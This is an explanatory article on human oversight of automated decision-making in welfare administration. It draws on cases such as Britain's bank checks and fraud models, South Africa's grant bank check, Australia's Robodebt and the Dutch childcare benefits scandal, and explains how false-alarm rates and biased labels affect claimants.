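# Human oversight of AI in the economy and public administration: monitoring, automated decisions and the risk of lock-in

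## What human oversight means when software helps run an economy

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an automated system, judge what it produces and can step in when something goes wrong. In the economy and in public administration, these systems check bank records, score benefit claims, rank workers and borrowers, and make or prepare official decisions. Some use machine learning, but many just apply a fixed rule. Governments keep buying more of them. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that American states facing federal penalties for food-stamp payment errors are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications before paying benefits. Lawmakers often respond by requiring a person somewhere in the process, but how much that person can do depends on where in the process they are placed.

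### One claim, five steps

Ruth, an invented claimant, lives in England and receives Universal Credit, the main British means-tested benefit for people of working age. When her brother dies, relatives send her money for the funeral, and for three weeks her account holds more than the benefit's savings limit.

Britain's Eligibility Verification Measure lets the government require banks to identify accounts that meet certain indicators. According to a factsheet from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), banks hand over details of the account and its holder, and of how the account meets the indicators. A bank that shares more, such as transaction records, risks a penalty. This restriction protects the account holder's privacy, but it also leaves out context. If eleven cousins pay in money marked "funeral", the department learns that the balance crossed a threshold but not where the money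 came from or what it was for.

Her account now carries a flag, which is only a reason to look at it. Statistical models can also raise flags. The department is testing one that picks Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21 per cent of reviews found a payment error, though that figure appears to describe the review programme as a whole, not the new model.

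In the third step, software turns the flag into a proposed decision to suspend Ruth's payments and recover three weeks' money. The software is fictional, but the outcome is realistic. The British charity CPAG explains that flagged claims go through the department's ordinary processes, which can end in a suspension or a changed entitlement.

A caseworker then reviews the proposal. The DWP has promised not to decide entitlement on the banks' information alone, and *BBW and JUSTICE Briefing PAFER Consideration of Lords Amendments* (2025), a paper by the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE, describes an amendment that requires a human to be involved in any decision to amend a benefit. Ruth's caseworker approves the suspension anyway.

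Ruth appeals and sends her bank statements and the undertaker's invoice. Somebody reads them and she wins, but by then she has gone six weeks without the money.

Something very similar has happened in South Africa. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) describes how an automated bank check can refuse an unemployed applicant the Social Relief of Distress grant because relatives have paid funeral money into the account, without giving the applicant a chance to explain the deposit. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the High Court found the automated vetting unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

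### Who is deciding?

Most of the field's vocabulary describes what happens between the proposal and the letter to Ruth. If the letter goes out automatically, this is automated decision-making (ADM), in which software produces a decision about a person with little or no human judgement in the individual case. ADM does not require machine learning, and *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also counts systems of plain programmed rules. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reserves the term for decisions without any direct human intervention. The wider definition has the advantage of covering cases where a person is present but does next to nothing.

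Software is decision support if it scores, ranks or recommends and a person formally decides, as when a caseworker studies the file and makes up her own mind.

There is also an arrangement that looks like decision support on paper. The caseworker has the power to refuse, but in practice accepts whatever the system suggests. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, named this quasi-automation. One of his examples is the police officer who searches airline passengers on an algorithm's tip; the EU's border agency reckoned that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Wagner offers seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation:

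- how much time the person has for the task
- how well qualified the person is
- how much legal liability falls on the person if the system fails
- how much support the person gets
- whether the person must adapt to the system or the system serves the person
- whether the person can see all the relevant information
- whether the person has the authority to change the decision, and regularly uses it

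Ruth's caseworker lacks some of the information she needs. The cousins' payments are not on her screen, and she will find out about them only if she takes the time to ask.

The criterion about authority needs some care. Reviewers may rarely override a system, meaning depart from its output, because they are rubber-stamping it or because it is very good. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those recommendations were right. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation, as a precaution, to presume that decisions are automated and supervise the system as if it ran alone.

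The same paper defines oversight as "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality or symbolic gesture. Oversight is "effective" if that involvement tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The two definitions overlap considerably, but "effective" puts more weight on what happens to people like Ruth. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) goes further in that direction and measures effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a conscientious caseworker who still lets the suspension through has not provided effective oversight in Ruth's case.

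### The gate and the switch

Engineers have long distinguished between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the loop metaphor obscures the real difference, which is causal. They call a person in the loop "constitutive" because her act is part of the decision, and the process produces no result without it. A person on the loop is "corrective" because the process runs to its end by default, and she can prevent, change or override the result from outside.

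A simple test is whether Ruth's suspension waits while the caseworker is at lunch. The caseworker is in the loop if it does, but only on the loop if the letter goes out at two o'clock regardless, in which case the caseworker has missed the chance to stop it.

Only a person who can act before the letter takes effect can save Ruth's payment this month. An auditor who reviews last month's suspensions protects later claimants, as does an official who sets limits in advance, such as requiring a question before any suspension when a balance has been above the limit for less than a month. Baum and Laux count all three as on the loop.

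Baum and Laux argue that a nominal gate, which lets nothing happen to Ruth without a human act, may protect her worse than a working switch. A caseworker who must click "approve" on every file, and does so without judgement, is fully in the loop but oversees nothing. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the process and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Such a person need not touch each file. For example, a caseworker who approves 300 proposals a day protects Ruth less than an analyst who approves none but looks over the whole batch before it goes out, notices that forty of the suspensions involve a balance that rose and fell within a month, and holds all forty.

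This argument is conceptual, with no measurements of its own, and it compares a good version of one arrangement with a bad version of the other. A caseworker with enough time and the full records might well do better than the analyst. Working on the loop is also difficult, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, because the person must stay vigilant without doing the work herself, which leaves less to hold her attention.

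Often the same person both operates an AI system and oversees it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this in commercial software, where an AI agent asks its user for approval as it works and the user becomes its overseer. Baum and Laux see a conflict of roles, since it is hard for people to keep a critical distance from a process they are also operating. They suggest placing an independent overseer at another level to look at overall patterns or compliance with the rules.

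### What the person is for

Policymakers who put a human into an automated process rarely say what that person should do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine possible roles in *Humans in the Loop* and point out that we can't tell whether a person improves a system until someone has specified that person's role.

The obvious job of human oversight is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and, if they did not answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. The difference suggests that reviewers helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest, but they still approved many false accusations.

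Exercising discretion is a separate job, because the system may have applied the rule correctly. Suppose Ruth missed the deadline for answering the department's letter in the week of the funeral. Every fact in the file is correct, but a caseworker can still decide that the missed deadline should not count against her. This makes decisions less consistent, because the next claimant who replies late may get a stricter caseworker, whereas software is good at treating like cases alike.

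People also want someone to give reasons. A claimant who knows why she lost her benefit can accept the decision or challenge it. Martin and Waldman, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw decisions as less legitimate the larger the part AI played in them. But involving a person can make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the explanation is true, and a caseworker who does not know why the software flagged a claimant can only offer a plausible explanation after the fact.

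Someone should also be responsible for a wrongful suspension, and it is fair to choose a person who had the power, information and time to decide. The problem arises when an organisation assigns the blame without giving that person control. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died, after a confusing touchscreen had left the crew unsure which station was steering. Crootof and colleagues note that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same navigation system. The researcher M. C. Elish calls people in the captain's position "moral crumple zones" because the blame falls on them instead of the technology. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed AI oversight can likewise make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means of doing so.

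The last job of human oversight is to keep the power to stop a decision or a whole system. Ruth's caseworker can stop one suspension but probably cannot switch off the scheme. That power usually belongs to legislatures, courts, auditors or regulators, whose control over whether and how an agency uses a system may be called institutional oversight. South Africa's High Court exercised it. Stopping a system also has drawbacks, since the system that wrongly refuses some people may also be the one that pays everybody else.

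These aims conflict in daily work. More discretion means less uniformity. Giving careful reasons and checking carefully both take time, which the agency probably bought the software to save. Heavy personal liability may make a caseworker more careful, or it may make her afraid to depart from a recommendation that could turn out to be right. Crootof and colleagues add that some of the roles have nothing to do with accuracy, since a legislator may want a human present out of respect for the claimant, or to slow things down, even if that means more mistakes. An agency that promises Ruth "human oversight" promises her little unless it says which of these it means.

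### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Critics of automated administration tend to make three claims without separating them: that it makes harmful errors, that it can steer people's behaviour, and, most far-reaching, that it can lock a society into an arrangement that people cannot leave. Someone can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

The claim about errors is the easiest to check. Checking it requires a sample of decisions, a reliable way to tell which were wrong, and some account of how the mistakes harmed the people concerned. The Michigan audit provides this kind of evidence.

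An error rate doesn't measure steering. Suppose Ruth, after her appeal, refuses to hold money for relatives again, or stops claiming altogether. The system has then changed her behaviour, and it could have done so even with a correct decision. To show steering, a researcher has to compare what people do with and without the system. Predictions are a poor substitute for that comparison. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, suggests that widespread persuasive AI might come to determine people's beliefs almost entirely, but this is a conjecture about the future and doesn't measure how a benefit system or a recommendation feed affects anyone now. Steering need not be sinister, since a reminder to report a change of income also steers people.

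The claim about permanence concerns lock-in, a state in which an arrangement or belief has become very unlikely to change, although other outcomes were once possible. Scholars disagree about details, such as whether the word should refer to the state or the process that leads to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the best-known argument that lock-in could happen on a large scale. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, with each loss weakening their hold on the rest. The argument is based on incentives, and testing it would require evidence of whether anyone has tried to abandon such a system, what they had to give up, and whether the staff, skills and records needed to do the work another way still existed.

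Evidence for one claim can count against another. MIDAS did serious harm, and after a class-action lawsuit Michigan committed to involving a human in every fraud determination. The case strongly supports the claim about errors, but it also counts against lock-in, as far as one case can, because people noticed the damage and forced a change. An accurate and popular system might be harder to leave, because few people would sue over it and a government could let the last caseworkers who knew how to do the job by hand retire without anyone objecting.

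## How records of economic life become risk flags

Many errors in automated administration happen before a caseworker opens the file. To produce a flag like Ruth's, an agency links records about a person from several databases, then checks them against a rule or runs them through a trained model that scores each case. The agency sets a threshold score and queues the cases above it for review. A mistake in the early steps can easily go uncorrected, because the caseworker mostly sees what those steps passed on.

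### From a bank balance to a queue

Record linkage means working out which entries in different databases belong to the same person. Small differences between entries can prevent a match. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), staff at one British benefits office could type an address in several formats, which made it harder to match two records of the same claimant. If a link is missing, the agency may overpay. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it had overpaid £73 million because it failed to count claimants' income from other benefits. A wrong link puts one person under suspicion because of another person's money.

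The design of the British bank checks creates a risk of this kind. Under DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), the department may not give banks the names of claimants, so a bank searches for accounts that receive a benefit, adds any other accounts with the same holder, and reports the matches. But some claimants cannot manage their own affairs, and an appointee receives the benefit for them. If the appointee has £20,000 of her own, the bank must report her, although her savings have nothing to do with the claim. The department promises to set such cases aside once it spots them.

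A record can also be out of date, even when it belongs to the right person. May (2026) reports in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* that South Africa's grants agency, Sassa, used tax records that lagged by 18 months. Someone who had lost her job a year earlier could still appear employed in those records.

The next step is to compare the records with a rule. Universal Credit shrinks gradually as a claimant's savings rise from £6,000 to £16,000, and stops above that. Software can apply that rule perfectly and still get the wrong answer, because a bank balance is only a stand-in for savings. Averaged income can mislead in the same way. Suppose a cleaner earns £1,800 in March and nothing in April, and reports both months correctly. A program that averages her income, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did, will show £900 of undeclared income in April. Officials can also get the rule itself wrong.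 The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that flawed guidance contributed to 26,000 British carers being wrongly recorded as overpaid.

Some agencies also use a trained model. Since May 2022 the DWP has run one on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to support new claimants until their first payment. An algorithm analyses past claims and caseworkers' conclusions about them to find combinations of features associated with fraud. The resulting model scores each new request. A score above the threshold pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who doesn't see the score. According to the National Audit Office, the queue also contains a control group of other requests, so caseworkers cannot assume that the model flagged every case they review. These precautions are sensible, since a caseworker who knew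 that a request had scored high might look for reasons to refuse it.

Waiting in a queue burdens even people whose claims turn out to be correct. The median delay for advances was one day. A full review of an existing claim is harder on the claimant. She has two weeks to send in evidence, and the department may suspend her payments if she misses the deadline. A telephone interview usually follows.

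### The arithmetic of false alarms

How many of the flagged people have really received a wrong payment? The answer depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all claims that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong claims that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct claims that it flags anyway. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are wrong:

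precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction counts the wrong claims that the system flags, and the bottom counts all the flags.

If 2% of 1,000,000 claims are wrong, there are 20,000 wrong claims and 980,000 correct ones. A system that detects 80% of the wrong claims flags 16,000 and misses 4,000. If it also flags 5% of the correct claims, that adds 49,000 false flags. Only 16,000 of the 65,000 flags are right, a precision of about 25%. Although the system sounds accurate, about three out of four people it flags have correct claims. This happens because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate affects many people.

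Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. The middle row below shows the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Wrong claims detected | Correct claims flagged | True flags | False flags | Wrong claims missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 19,000 | 196,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 16,000 | 49,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
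| High | 50% | 1% | 10,000 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 51% |

An agency can't choose a row on statistics alone, because the choice depends on how much harm a false flag does compared with a missed error. A false flag that suspends a payment does far more harm than one that leads to a phone call. In practice, the number of available staff may determine the choice. British agents who review Universal Credit claims completed an average of 1.07 reviews a day in 2024-25. At that rate, reviewing the 65,000 flags in the example would take about 61,000 working days, about 46,000 of them spent on claims with nothing wrong.

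The result also depends heavily on what the agency counts as wrong. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government put benefit fraud at 2.2% of spending. But when the DWP checked a random sample of claims for its annual statistics, it found something incorrect in 24% of them, because it counted any discrepancy of 10p or more. With 24% as the base rate in the example, the same software produces 192,000 true flags and 38,000 false ones, and precision rises to 83%. An agency can therefore make a system look very good by counting flags on trivial errors as successes.

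### What a model learns from old investigations

A model learns to recognise fraud from past cases that somebody has labelled fraudulent or honest. Most claims have never been investigated, so nobody knows whether they were fraudulent.

Imagine two towns with 10,000 claims each, 2% of them wrong in both towns. Investigators have checked 2,000 random claims in Northtown and found 40 wrong ones. In Southtown they have checked 200 and found 4. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as honest, the apparent error rate is 0.4% in Northtown and 0.04% in Southtown, and the model will rate Northtown as ten times as risky. More investigators will then go there and find more wrong claims, which will be used in the next round of training.

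The developers can avoid this mistake by training only on claims that somebody has investigated. In the example, this gives the right answer, 2% in each town, but only because the investigators chose claims at random. Investigators usually follow hunches, tip-offs and older rules. If they have mostly looked for undeclared partners, the data will contain few examples of hidden savings, and the model will be poor at finding them. The labels also depend on caseworkers' judgment. If caseworkers have tended to distrust foreign documents, some honest applicants will be labelled as fraudsters, and people who resemble them will get high scores.

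Random checks are the best remedy, since they show how much fraud there is among people nobody suspected. In a letter to Parliament, the DWP says it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, and it estimates the loss in 2024-25 at between nothing and £60 million. But it does have the control group, and the National Audit Office reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk when compared with that group.

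The DWP's advances model also refers some groups more often than confirmed fraud justifies. In July 2025 the department published a fairness analysis that compared how often the model referred people in each group with how often caseworkers confirmed the fraud. The model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals. Biased labels could explain this, but the analysis doesn't identify the cause. According to IBTimes UK, the Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged disabled people. The department couldn't test whether the advances model does the same, because too few claimants answered its equality questionnaire. Age was the only one of nine legally protected characteristics it could test. The DWP concluded that using the model was still reasonable and proportionate.

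### South Africa's bank check

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency help during the Covid pandemic, paying R350 a month to unemployed adults who had no income or other grant. Sassa checked applicants against government databases, and its head of grants operations, Brenton van Vrede, later admitted to May's investigators that this excluded many people who should have qualified. The agency then turned to the banks, at first for appeals and later for the main assessment. Sassa sends the banks a file of applicants, and the banks, without using a trained model, add up all the money that came into each account in the previous month and report whether the total is above the income limit, now R624.

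Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant until January 2023, when the bank check found additional income. She told the court that her only income had been R1,000 towards her mother's burial. Her testimony was one of 79 in the case.

When people complained about such results, Sassa asked the bank's IT staff whether the program had made a mistake. Van Vrede thought the risk of error was small because the program only adds up deposits. He was probably right about the addition, but Sibya had complained that a funeral contribution was treated as income, and checking the addition would not have revealed that problem.

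It is difficult to say how many people the bank checks shut out. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. New regulations that month made the bank check decisive wherever it conflicted with the databases, but they also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and required everyone to apply online. Wits University describes a larger drop, from 16 million beneficiaries at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, but this compares two different counts. According to the High Court judgment, Twala (2025), 16 million is the number of people who benefited in the grant's early stages, while 5.6 million is the number of approvals in April 2022.

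Applications fell at the same time, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and about 69% were approved in both months. The bank check may have refused the wrong people or put others off applying, but it cannot explain the whole fall in approvals. In March 2023, after a lawsuit had led the government to raise the limit to R624, 14 million people applied and 8.3 million got the grant.

The best-known estimate of wrongful refusals has similar limits. In an October 2021 report that the applicants cited in court, the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit estimated that the system was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, without auditing individual refusals. Their figure concerns the database checks in the period before the bank check took priority.

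In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala struck down both kinds of check. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money they have a legal right to, so a one-off gift for a funeral is neither. He found that the databases still listed people who had long since left a job or a course, and that the bank check ignored the purpose of a deposit and the fact that some families share an account. He also concluded that the government had kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

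The National Treasury rejected that charge. It argued that no other method could prove an individual's income as reliably, and that leaving irregular payments out of the definition could raise the grant's cost by up to R60 billion a year. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the appeal hearing, counsel for Sassa warned that using people to process some 15 million applicants would cause "administrative paralysis". The applicants' counsel replied that if the state wants fewer recipients, it should change the eligibility criteria openly.

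Banks could count only deposits that recur every month, which would have spared Sibya. The difficulty for the Treasury is that casual workers are often paid irregularly, so this change would also miss some real earnings. An agency has to decide which of these mistakes it prefers. If its program treats every deposit as income, that choice is already built in, and nobody has to defend it.

The checks continue because the appeal suspended Twala's order. GroundUp's *Spotlight on social grants* shows that the government was still waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment on 25 November 2026. Sassa's contracts with six banks run until July 2027 and also cover six-monthly checks on other grants, including those for children and older people.

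### Britain's bank notices and benefit reviews

Britain's bank checks are much newer. Parliament created the power in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, and the DWP issued its first notice to banks in late October 2026. The DWP uses the notices, which cover three benefits, to look for undeclared savings and long stays abroad. It is starting with a small number of institutions, partly to find out which indicators produce too many false positives. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* predicts savings of £1.2 billion by 2030-31.

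In South Africa the bank's answer could decide the matter, whereas the DWP must make its own enquiries first. This is safer in principle, but no results yet show how well those enquiries work. The Public Accounts Committee wants the DWP to report every year on how often it uses its new powers and what effect they have.

There is more evidence about Targeted Case Review, the programme for which the DWP is now testing a model. It began in February 2022 with seven agents and had about 6,000 by 2024-25. Until recently it chose claims by fairly simple rules, plus some at random. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a minister ruled out algorithmic risk scoring in the selection. In October 2026 the government told Parliament that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The trial is compatible with that statement because a review is not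 a fraud investigation, but an agent who suspects fraud during a review will pass the case to the fraud team.

Researchers and the department cite different figures about the programme, and both can be right. The researchers' 21% also appears in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which records 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. More than 900,000 reviews found nothing wrong. The 21% includes people whom the department was underpaying, and it predates the trial of the model. As the programme grew, the share of reviews that found an incorrect claim fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024-25.

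The department puts the savings at £1.7 billion. Much of this kind of saving is an estimate of what the department would have kept overpaying if nobody had intervened. For the period up to March 2025, the department reports £1,168 million if it credits all future savings to the month when an agent found the error, and £581 million if it counts each saving only when the wrong payment would have gone out. Running the programme cost about £358 million over those years. Even on the lower figure, it seems to have saved more than it cost, although this leaves out the time and worry of the people under review.

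It is less clear whether the targeting works. In 2024-25 the reviews found errors in 20% of claims, while the random sample for the national statistics found them in 24%. On the face of it, random selection would have worked better. The DWP replies that the reviews look for larger errors, while the sample counts discrepancies of 10p. In its equality analysis, it credits targeting with finding about 12 percentage points more error. Since the programme already reviews some claims at random, the department could settle the matter by publishing the error rates for random and targeted reviews, using the same definition of an error. The new model should also have to outperform random selection on this measure.

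Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson's *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), based on 22 interviews, is the first empirical study of how the reviews affect claimants. The three researchers expect millions of claimants to be reviewed in the coming years. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), one claimant describes being reviewed repeatedly although the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her case can't show how common such harm is, but it shows that a false flag can do much more harm than an hour of paperwork would.

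### Monitoring by banks and employers

Banks also monitor their customers, mainly because the law requires them to look for money laundering. Their software searches for patterns such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit, and an analyst then decides whether to alert the authorities. Laundering makes up a small share of payments, so false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Banks often don't find out whether a customer they reported was guilty, so they have few reliable examples to learn from. A market trader who deposits her takings every evening may look like a launderer, and the law may forbid the bank to tell her why it is asking questions.

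Employers collect other kinds of records, such as keystrokes, locations or the time between two parcel scans. These measurements can be exact and still mislead, as the South African deposits did. A warehouse worker who stops to help a colleague lift a heavy box will show up as idle. She may also find it harder than a benefit claimant to learn that she was flagged, because a manager who distrusts her numbers can offer her fewer shifts without saying why.

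### What monitoring achieves

Even a flagging system with a precision of 25% can spare many people an unnecessary review. Without flags, an agency can check everybody, check at random or check nobody. In the worked example, an agency that picked claims at random would have to review 800,000 to find 16,000 errors, as many as the flagging system finds. It would review 784,000 people with correct claims, compared with 49,000 under the flagging system.

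Overpayments also hurt claimants, who usually have to pay the money back, and the debt is smaller if somebody notices early. *Welfare trends report* (2026), from the OBR, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, shows fraud and error in Universal Credit falling from 14.7% of spending in 2021-22 to 8.5% in 2025-26. Monitoring probably explains some of the fall, but the department also restored some ordinary controls it had suspended during the pandemic, and the OBR warns that there is limited evidence about what drove the trend. Machine learning has contributed little so far, with the advances model saving an estimated £4.4 million in three years.

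The same methods can help people who are owed money. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model that flags child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so a caseworker can step in. The DWP estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. A false alarm means little more than an unneeded phone call for the family, so the department can set a much lower threshold for flagging cases than it could for a system that stops payments.

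Much more work of this kind could be done. According to the Public Accounts Committee, British claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion in 2024-25 because they had not told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about a change in their circumstances, such as a disability that had got worse. Bank balances won't reveal most of those cases. But the reviews already find some underpayments, and the DWP could publish how many, instead of combining them with overpayments in a single figure for "incorrectness".

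## How flags and rules become official decisions

A flag puts a claim in a queue. To turn the flag into a decision, an agency needs rules that a program can follow, and someone has to extract those rules from a statute that legislators wrote for human readers.

### From statute to code

Suppose the benefit law requires claimants to report a change in their circumstances promptly, unless they have good reason for delay. This wording is invented, but many real laws resemble it. Ruth reported her relatives' money seventeen days after it arrived. A caseworker could ask what happened, learn that she was arranging her brother's funeral, and conclude that she had been prompt enough.

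A programmer has to settle such questions before Ruth's case arises. She defines a "change in circumstances" as a change in the database fields for address, household, earnings or savings. "Promptly" calls for judgement, which she replaces with a threshold of 14 days. "Good reason" is harder to define. If the programmer leaves it out, Ruth is late and has no excuse. If she writes a closed list of excuses, such as a hospital stay or the death of a husband or child, Ruth still loses, because the list doesn't include brothers. The program could also refer a case to a caseworker whenever a late claimant offers a reason. That comes closest to the statute, but it uses the staff time that the agency wanted to save.

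Some of this is an improvement. With a published limit of 14 days, Ruth knows what the rule requires, whereas "promptly" may mean different things in Leeds and Hull. But the programmer now exercises a power that the law gave to caseworkers. Bovens and Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), after studying how the Netherlands automated student grants and traffic fines. If a programmer reads a word too strictly, she harms everyone to whom it applies, rather than just the people on one caseworker's list, and she may not realise that she has made a legal decision.

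Programmers also get the law wrong. The American law professor Danielle Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 incorrect rules. Because some of them set income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law, the system refused public health insurance to breast cancer patients.

Legislators can make the same sort of mistake. Since March 2026, New Zealand's social development ministry has had to review certain payments at least once every 52 weeks, and it can suspend them. The law exempts some payments from suspension but left out the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills, so a review of one entitlement could also stop a pensioner's heating money. Because the error was in the Act, software that applied the law correctly would have reproduced it. Thousands of pensioners and veterans missed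 out, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some were* (2026).

### Fixed rules, trained scores and agents

With fixed rules, the same facts always give the same result, and anyone who has the rules can recalculate it by hand. A person can change the outcome by rewriting a rule or correcting a fact. She can spare a single claimant from a bad rule only if the designers have let her override the result.

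A trained score is harder to analyze, because a model may combine dozens of features and no single line of code explains why Ruth scored 0.8. But a caseworker can read the file before the score affects the claimant, and the agency can change the threshold, retrain the model or remove a feature, such as nationality, that it should never have included.

AI agents carry out a chain of steps towards a goal. Varghese, in *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*, gives the example of a resident who asks for a visa renewal. The agent checks whether she is eligible, retrieves her records, looks for missing documents, submits the application, pays the fee and sends her updates. If an official reviews the result only at the end, the agent has already submitted the application and paid the fee. If it retrieved the wrong woman's records, every later step will repeat the error, and the application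 will still look complete to the official. It makes more sense to put the human check before the steps that are hard to undo, and to limit which systems the agent can use.

Simple software can do a lot of damage. Of the three cases below, only the Dutch one used a trained model, and none used an AI agent.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used between 2015 and 2019 to reclaim alleged overpayments. Centrelink pays benefits fortnightly, and each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. Centrelink's program spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, so anyone with uneven earnings, such as a cleaner paid only in March, could appear to have undeclared income.

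The program then turned that income into a debt. Consider a student who works for half the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. She has earned A$13,000, which comes to A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 (invented but plausible rates), the program works out her debt like this:

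(500 − 150) × 0.5 × 13 = A$2,275

She actually owes nothing, and she is hardly unusual, since many people claim benefits precisely because their earnings have stopped or become irregular.

When the figures didn't match, Centrelink wrote to the person and asked her to explain the difference online. She might have to find payslips from a job she had left years before. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find them, the program used the average and Centrelink demanded the money. Previously, staff had checked discrepancies by asking employers for records. Under the new process, claimants had to disprove debts that the government had never established, although the law required the government to prove them.

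The change saved Centrelink a great deal of work. It had previously followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at the height of the scheme it sent about that many letters a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that averaging alone could not prove a debt. It then refunded the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had forecast savings of almost A$4.8 billion, but the Commission calculated that the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million.

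The false debts came from the decision to average, so clerks applying the same rule with pocket calculators would have produced them too. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation, and the government went ahead anyway. But the software let the government issue false debts by the hundred thousand, quickly and at low cost. Clerks could never have worked that fast, and a few of them might have wondered why so many people with casual jobs suddenly owed money.

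### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on an estimate. From 2013 it used a trained model to score applications for the risk of errors. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the officials who checked the flagged applications got no explanation of the score.

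Officials, not the model, stopped parents' allowances, and they also pursued parents whom no model had flagged. A special team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped the allowances of parents who used them, without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The best-known case involved about 300 families.

The worst damage came from the way officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. A family with a €12,000 bill and a €10,000 allowance, for example, had to pay €2,000. If the parents could show receipts for only €1,700, a proportionate rule might have cost them a few hundred euros, but the tax authority reclaimed the whole €10,000. Officials could then label the parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. The country's highest administrative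 court accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The cabinet resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. The government has since recognised more than 35,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

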